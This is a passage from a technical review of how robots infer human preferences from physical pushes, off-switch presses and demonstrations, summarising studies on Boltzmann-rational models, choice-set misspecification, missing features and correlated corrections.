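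Effort also affects what the robot would infer when a person doesn't push, since "no push" is one of the displacements. This follows from the formula, but Jeon and colleagues do not test it. Another person in the same example might like the arm where it is and value the options at 0, −1, −2 and −3. If the formula leaves out effort, she is about 20 times as likely to leave the arm alone as someone who wants the mug as low as possible, but only about three times as likely if it includes effort. A robot that ignored effort would therefore treat the lack of a push as much stronger evidence of approval than it is. Other things also affect whether people step in. Wang and colleagues report from an earlier analysis of their study that people intervened sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent.

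### Learning from the off switch

The off-switch game is about whether a robot has an incentive to let someone switch it off. In reward-rational choice, the person has already pressed the switch, and the robot uses that fact to revise its objective.

Suppose the rest of the planned path is worth either +4 or −4 compared with stopping, and the robot considers both equally likely. The robot assumes that the person switches it off with probability 1/(1 + exp(βv)), where v is the path's value and a higher β means the person chooses the better option more reliably. At β = 0.5, this probability is 0.88 for the bad path and 0.12 for the good one, so after the person presses the switch, the robot believes the path is bad with probability 0.88. At β = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, so the same press raises the robot's belief only from 0.50 to 0.60.

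The grounding can also mislead the robot. For example, someone might hit the switch while the arm is carrying a mug over her laptop. In the table, "off" stands for a path on which the arm stays where it is until the task would have ended. If the planned path would soon have cleared the laptop, a robot that measures time spent above it would treat the press as evidence that she likes the mug there. This result also comes from the formula, not from an experiment. A designer could avoid it by grounding "off" in a different path, such as one on which someone takes the mug away.

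### Combining evidence

A robot may receive demonstrations during training, pushes at work and then a press of the off switch. Jeon and colleagues combine them by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate choice set, grounding and β for each:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r, C₁) × … × P(cₙ | r, Cₙ)

One case study starts with 1,371 possible weightings of efficiency, distance from a person and distance from a table. Together, one hand-written reward function, one improved path and one comparison between two paths rule out enough weightings that all the remaining ones give the right path in both training scenes and both test scenes.

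Multiplication assumes that the acts are independent once the reward is fixed. In the switch-off example, two presses at β = 0.5 raise the probability of the bad path to 0.98, and five presses at β = 0.1 raise it to 0.88. That is reasonable if each press is a separate judgement, but if one frightened person jabs the button five times, the robot counts one judgement as five. Pushes raise the same problem, because someone may push the arm down and then push again to fix the tilt that the first push caused. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses this by learning from a sequence of pushes together, whereas earlier online methods did not account for how the pushes were connected.

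Independence also fails when a person can choose between kinds of feedback. Someone who switches the robot off when she could have pushed it has rejected every push as well as the planned path. Jeon and colleagues call this decision a meta-choice and model it with the same rule, one level up:

P(type i | r) ∝ exp(β₀ × average reward of the paths that type i would produce)

The robot multiplies this by the probability of the particular act within that type. The coefficient β₀ measures how well the person chooses between types of feedback, so she can often choose the right type and still push a heavy arm clumsily.

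They tested the idea on a simulated agent that crosses a grid to a goal and should avoid lava. A simulated person could correct its path or switch it off. In one layout every correction led through lava, so switching off was the better choice, and in another correcting was better. In both, a robot that took account of the meta-choice ruled out more reward functions than one that ignored it. It became more confident that lava was bad when the person switched it off, and it learned that reaching the goal mattered when she corrected it. It also had lower regret in new layouts, and its advantage grew with β₀.

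In that test the robot knew the true β₀, which a real robot would not. Jeon and colleagues ran a second simulation in which the robot could assume the wrong value, averaging over 50 random reward functions. If the person chose between feedback types at least somewhat rationally, an error in β₀ changed the robot's beliefs very little. If she chose at random and the robot assumed otherwise, its beliefs were badly wrong and its regret was high. They advise dropping the assumption of a rational choice between types for people who show little sign of making one. This matters for real robot arms because a person may reach for the switch because it is closer, because she is afraid to touch the robot or because nobody has told her that it learns from pushes.

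### What later work kept

The sum over options is often the hardest part of the framework to compute. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) points out that a demonstration requires a sum over every possible behaviour, which is impractical when there are many behaviours and the reward is not linear. The paper replaces this sum with rankings of paths the learner has observed, in which a good demonstration ranks above the learner's own attempts. Its method beat two standard ways of combining demonstrations and preferences in four simulated environments. More kinds of feedback did not always help, since good demonstrations alone worked best in two of the four. The paper's list of feedback types includes rankings for improvements and for "off" but leaves the entry for corrections blank.

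In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description across ten simulated environments. Like Jeon and colleagues, they define a correction as a choice from a full set of options, but they train on pairs that treat the corrected path as an improvement on the original. In the locomotion environments, reward functions learned from corrections and demonstrations matched the true reward less closely than those learned from the other feedback types. In preliminary tests with a simulated runner, corrections were the weakest type, and every combination of types that excluded corrections did better than any of its types alone.

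This is weak evidence against learning from pushes. No person took part, and a trained software agent produced each "correction", which was a better stretch of motion. How closely a reward function matched the true reward also poorly predicted how well an agent trained on it performed.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also adopts the framework and treats a correction as a choice between two paths. It compares how far each kind of feedback narrows the set of possible rewards when a perfectly rational teacher knows the true one. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the set most, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, the order was comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and stops. A demonstration ranks the best path above many alternatives at once but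 doesn't rank those alternatives against each other, whereas enough comparisons rank every path. A stop is evidence only about the rest of the path it interrupts.

Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous in another. In the mug example, no number of pushes in a kitchen without a laptop will teach the robot to avoid laptops. Their algorithm first picks environments that expose different aspects of the reward and then picks feedback within them. In tests on two sets of 50 simulated grid worlds, it reduced regret in the ten worlds held out from each set to zero or nearly zero for every kind of feedback. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback left more regret. The teacher in these tests was an algorithm with access to the true reward, so the results show the most that feedback can convey, and people's pushes may convey less.

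### New evidence from real corrections

The two 2026 studies of people supervising a block-placing arm offer a more direct test. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict when people would step in. One version received seven features of the robot's motion, and the other only a Boltzmann score based on the efficiency of its path. Over 200 random divisions of the data, the seven-feature version better identified which paths people would correct. Removing the efficiency score from that version usually made its predictions worse, so efficiency helps predict corrections but is not enough on its own. The result is evidence against using path length as a stand-in for what people want, but Boltzmann choice might still predict interventions well with a better reward function.

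Wang and Fitzgerald learned from pairs, as in the improvement row, without assuming that a corrected path is the best one available. They compared each corrected path with the part of the robot's plan that it replaced, either as a whole or at 30 matched points. They measured the difference between the inferred goal and the true one by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. The average was 0.70 for whole paths and 0.07 for matched points. The matched-point average rose to 1.57 when a weighted sum of features replaced the neural network that scored the robot's behaviour. The 2017 rule also uses a weighted sum, so it may not capture all the information in a correction, at least with the features used here. The learned scores worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

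In Ngui and colleagues' method, the robot's motion stays fixed while the person moves objects around it until the motion is acceptable. They do not present this as reward-rational choice, but it fits if the person's options are arrangements of the scene, each standing for the same motion in that arrangement. They tested the method on a scene with a cup beside a laptop, where the robot had to avoid only the laptop. None of their models could identify which object mattered when trained on examples that moved the arm. When trained on examples that moved the laptop, one model learned a preference close to the true one, while the others marked too wide an area or failed to link the preference to the laptop. Ngui and colleagues made all the examples themselves, and they plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. A robot that accepted both kinds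 of correction would need that information to treat the person's decision between them as a meta-choice.

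## What goes wrong when people are not Boltzmann-rational?

Boltzmann-rational people make only random mistakes, each independent of the last. People who correct a robot arm by pushing it often make mistakes that don't fit this model. For example, someone who pushes a seven-jointed arm towards the table will usually also turn the cup it is holding a little, and may turn it the same way every time.

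Losey and colleagues simulated this problem with a point robot that carried coffee too high. The robot could learn about the cup's height and its distance from the person, but only the height was wrong. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the robot learned the right weights. When her pushes were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards her body, the robot also learned a preference about distance that she didn't have, and she had to push again to undo it.

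Their remedy, one-feature-at-a-time learning, assumes that each push is meant to change a single feature. Ideally, the robot would identify that feature by working out how its best path would change if it adjusted each weight in turn, then picking the weight whose effect best matches the push. That is too slow to do while the arm is moving. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature, so the robot can pick the feature that the push changed most. This works only if all the features are on comparable scales.

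In the earlier cup example, the original rule ended with weights of (0.4, 0.4) for closeness to the table and uprightness. The one-feature rule ended with (0.4, 0.5), so the robot learned nothing from the accidental tilt. The person can still correct several features during a task, because the robot chooses again at every moment which feature to update. In the simulation with biased pushes, the one-feature rule cut the average number of corrections from 5.24 to 3.56.

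A second user study compared the two rules on a real robot arm. Twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, used both rules on two tasks. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

| One-feature rule compared with the original | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | no significant difference | better |
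| Final error in cup angle | smaller | smaller |
| Final error in height | larger | smaller |
| Weight updates in the wrong direction | fewer | fewer |

The last row shows the clearest result, with F(1,81) = 44.91 for the cup's angle and 22.02 for its height. The height error in the simpler task may have been larger because the robot learned nothing about height from a push that turned the cup more than it lowered it. Participants thought they had less to undo with the one-feature robot, but they pushed about as hard and as long with either rule. The experimenters had also told them how each rule worked, so some may have learned to push in a way that suited the rule.

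### Missing features

Both rules assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person is correcting. Suppose it has a feature for height but not for tilt, and someone twists the cup upright. The twist also moves the robot's hand slightly, so the robot learns something false about height. Keeping a full probability distribution over θ would not prevent this, because the distribution covers only the weights of features the robot already has.

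In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot infer the rationality coefficient β, which designers usually fix in advance. They treat a low β as a warning that no value of θ explains the person's behaviour well. When that happens, the inferred β is low for every θ, which makes the behaviour weak evidence, so the robot's belief barely changes. The robot has to keep the length of θ fixed while inferring β, because doubling θ and halving β gives the same predictions.

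Inferring β and θ together is too slow for a moving arm, so for pushes they use a shortcut. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares the effort of the two:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u_h*‖²))

Here u_h is the actual push, u_h* is the smallest sufficient one, k is the number of dimensions of a push and λ is the weight on effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower a cup, so it gives a higher β̂ than a twist that happens to lower the cup. If a push has a squared effort of 10 when 9 would have been enough, the difference is 1. If 2 would have been enough, the difference is 8 and β̂ is one eighth as large.

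The robot then estimates how likely it is that a known feature explains the push, using pushes from earlier participants whose instructions show what they were trying to correct. In the report's notation, the update becomes

θ_new = θ_old + α·w·(Φ(ξ_intended) − Φ(ξ_planned))

where w runs from 0, if the robot is sure that none of its features explains the push, to 1, if it is sure that one does. At w = 1 this is the original rule.

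Twelve people tested the method on a real robot arm. When they corrected a feature the robot lacked, the method had significantly lower regret than the original rule (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. When they corrected a feature the robot had, there was no detectable difference. Although the method protects the robot from learning something false, it can't teach the robot about features it lacks, such as tilt.

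A low β̂ can also come from a clumsy push on a feature the robot does know, and a high β̂ does not prove that the robot has understood what the person wants. Bobu and colleagues found both problems in demonstrations where twelve people guided the arm by hand. In one task, people kept the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. When the arm started from one position, the robot correctly inferred a low β for every θ. From another position, some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that those people cared about the laptop. A richer set of features makes such mistakes more likely because it offers more ways to explain the same motion.

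In another task the robot had the right feature, closeness to the table, but its designers had defined it as a sum over the whole path. The best path by that definition lowers the cup to the table immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, which the robot treated as noise, and it needed several demonstrations to identify what they wanted.

### Which options did the person have?

Adding options to the choice set changes the Boltzmann model's predictions even if the new options make no real difference to the person. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) gives the example of two equally good routes round an obstacle, one on each side. The model predicts that half of people will go left. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand route lowers that prediction to a quarter.

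Bobu and colleagues tested this in an online study. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent of participants went left. In a second group, which saw three good routes on the right, 41 per cent went left, compared with a Boltzmann prediction of 23 per cent. Their proposed replacement, LESS, divides each path's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar paths there are, and it predicted 47.5 per cent for the second group. That group had only 37 people, so the 41 per cent is a rough figure, but it differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction and not from the LESS prediction.

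This problem arises constantly when a robot learns from paths, because some regions contain many similar paths and others contain few. The Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration in a crowded region and too much from one in a sparse region. With real demonstrations on a robot arm, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model for the laptop task when the robot had one demonstration and compared it with 100 sampled paths or fewer. The advantage disappeared with larger samples. When the robot pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent.

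The study did not include pushes. The simplified rule for pushes never sums over alternatives, so near-duplicates don't affect it. They can affect the version in reward-rational choice, which does sum over alternatives, because many different displacements of a seven-jointed arm leave the cup in almost the same place.

The choice set that the robot assumes can also contain options the person never had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive packet of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheap packet will conclude that she likes paying more. The same mistake can happen with a push. In the earlier example of a 10 cm push, the robot became 86 per cent sure that the person wanted the mug exactly 10 cm lower, because it assumed she could have pushed further. If 10 cm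 was as far as she could reach, the push does not favour that hypothesis over the hypothesis that she wanted the mug as low as possible, and the robot should be 50 per cent sure of each.

Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of assuming the wrong choice set with simulated demonstrations in four small grid worlds. When the best option was in both the person's real choice set and the robot's assumed one, a robot whose set was too small became overconfident and one whose set was too large became underconfident. The average regret was small, at 0.04 and −0.04 respectively. They prove that these errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and each pair of real and assumed sets is as likely as its reverse. Even then, a robot with the wrong set can still serve a particular person badly.

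The errors were much worse when the robot's assumed choice set included the best option but the person could not choose it, and the person also had options missing from that set. Mean regret was 2.06, and the worst case reached 24.7. In one example, every path open to the simulated person crossed lava, and she chose the one that crossed slightly less. All the alternatives in the robot's set crossed even less, so the robot concluded that she wanted to cross lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set, which makes this situation rarer. This does not fully solve the problem, since in the 10 cm example the robot goes wrong because its set is too large.

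### Errors that depend on one another

A robot that treats successive pushes as independent can learn the wrong objective. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, two robot arms carry a bag of groceries to the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time to redirect them, so the first push must squeeze or stretch the bag, and the next restores its shape. If the robot interprets the first push without the second, it learns that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

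The paper's method scores the sequence as a whole. For each candidate θ, the robot adds up the reward of the path that results from each push, giving recent pushes more weight, and subtracts the person's effort. Call this total D, and call the highest total that the same number of pushes could have achieved D*. Then

P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(D − D*)

The search for D* is slow, but the robot can do it for each candidate before the task begins. If the person cares about both the destination and the bag, a squeeze followed by a push that restores the bag scores close to the best possible.

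Nine people corrected a pair of real robot arms, and the robot had to identify their objective from three candidates. It was right 82 per cent of the time when it used the whole sequence of pushes, 53 per cent when it used only the final path and 31 per cent when it treated the pushes as independent. Guessing would have scored 33 per cent. Single pushes were bound to mislead in this task, so the gap should be smaller elsewhere. In a simpler simulated task with one robot, using only the final path worked about as well as using the whole sequence.

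One person's pushes can also be related because they reflect the same habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. If a robot already knows that she prefers short routes, the standard Boltzmann model predicts route B on the fifth day as confidently as on the first. Once the reward is fixed, her past choices don't affect the prediction.

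In their alternative, the person makes a Boltzmann-rational choice of policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. Each observed action then makes some policies more likely, so the robot comes to expect route A. They compared the two models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the standard model predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The policy model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other players, although it could adapt to each person only during the current game, which lasted under three minutes.

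The reward in these games was known, so the study tested prediction, not reward inference. Laidlaw and Dragan expect the better model to improve inference too, but leave that to future work. Even with that model, a robot that did not know the walker's reward could explain her four trips by habit or by a preference for route A, and it could not tell which was right by watching more trips of the same kind. It would face the same ambiguity with someone who tilts the cup every time she lowers it.

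### How much does a wrong model distort the reward?

Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated people with various systematic biases in *Human Irrationality* (2021). When the robot wrongly treated these people as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences could be so poor that it would have done better to keep its prior. But when it modeled the bias correctly, it learned more from some biased people than it could from a perfectly rational person. For example, a rational person might push the arm away from a laptop whether she cared about the laptop a little or a lot. If the robot knows that someone ignores small risks, it can infer from her push that she cares a lot.

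*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan, 2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model of the person can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. It also proves that, under further assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, 2022) proves that the Boltzmann model tolerates more kinds of departure from its assumptions than a model of perfectly optimal behaviour does.

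Suppose a person chooses between two paths, and we model her as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If she takes the worse path once in a thousand times, the model implies that the better one is worth 6.9 units more. If she takes it once in a million times, the difference is 13.8. The inferred difference in reward doubles, although her behaviour changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Hong and colleagues warn about this kind of sensitivity. It is much weaker when both choices are common. If she takes one path 50.1 per cent of the time instead of 50, the inferred difference changes by only 0.004.

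In both extreme cases, the robot still prefers the right path. Skalse and Abate ask whether the inferred reward leads to the right actions, and for that purpose the Boltzmann model works as long as the person's most likely action in each situation is optimal. If the robot instead assumed that people act perfectly optimally, a single mistake would rule out the true reward. The exact size of a reward matters more when the robot has to trade one feature against another, such as the cup's height against its tilt.

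The biases that Chan and colleagues found harmful can break the condition in Skalse and Abate's result. For example, someone who always pulls the cup towards her body will not push in the best direction most often, and more pushes will only make the robot more confident in its mistake. A shaking hand does not break the condition, because the person still pushes in the best direction more often than in any other. None of the three papers tested pushes. Two studied demonstrations, and Skalse and Abate studied a demonstrator whose whole policy the robot knows.

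### Attention as well as rationality

One recent proposal keeps the Boltzmann model but gives up the single β. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and pays little attention to how close it passes to a laptop. They give each feature its own coefficient:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i Φ_i(path))

Only the product of β_i and θ_i appears in the formula, so the robot can't tell from demonstrations alone whether the person doesn't care about the laptop (θ_i = 0) or wasn't attending to it (β_i = 0). The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names them, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. It then uses a high β_i for those features in the new demonstrations and a low β_i in the old ones.

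In a study with a real robot arm, twelve people gave extra demonstrations after three kinds of request. The normalised reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it first showed people its current behaviour. However, the robot adjusted its coefficients only when it named the feature. When Merker and colleagues applied the same adjustment to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the adjustment, the reward fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. Most of the gain therefore came from a better model of what people were attending to. The experimenters ensured that the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether it could find that feature itself.

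Merker and colleagues worked with demonstrations, but the same idea applies to pushes. The update rule would multiply each feature's change by its own coefficient, β_i. One-feature-at-a-time learning is the special case in which β_i is 1 for the feature that changed most and 0 for the rest. A robot could instead ask the person which feature she meant to correct.
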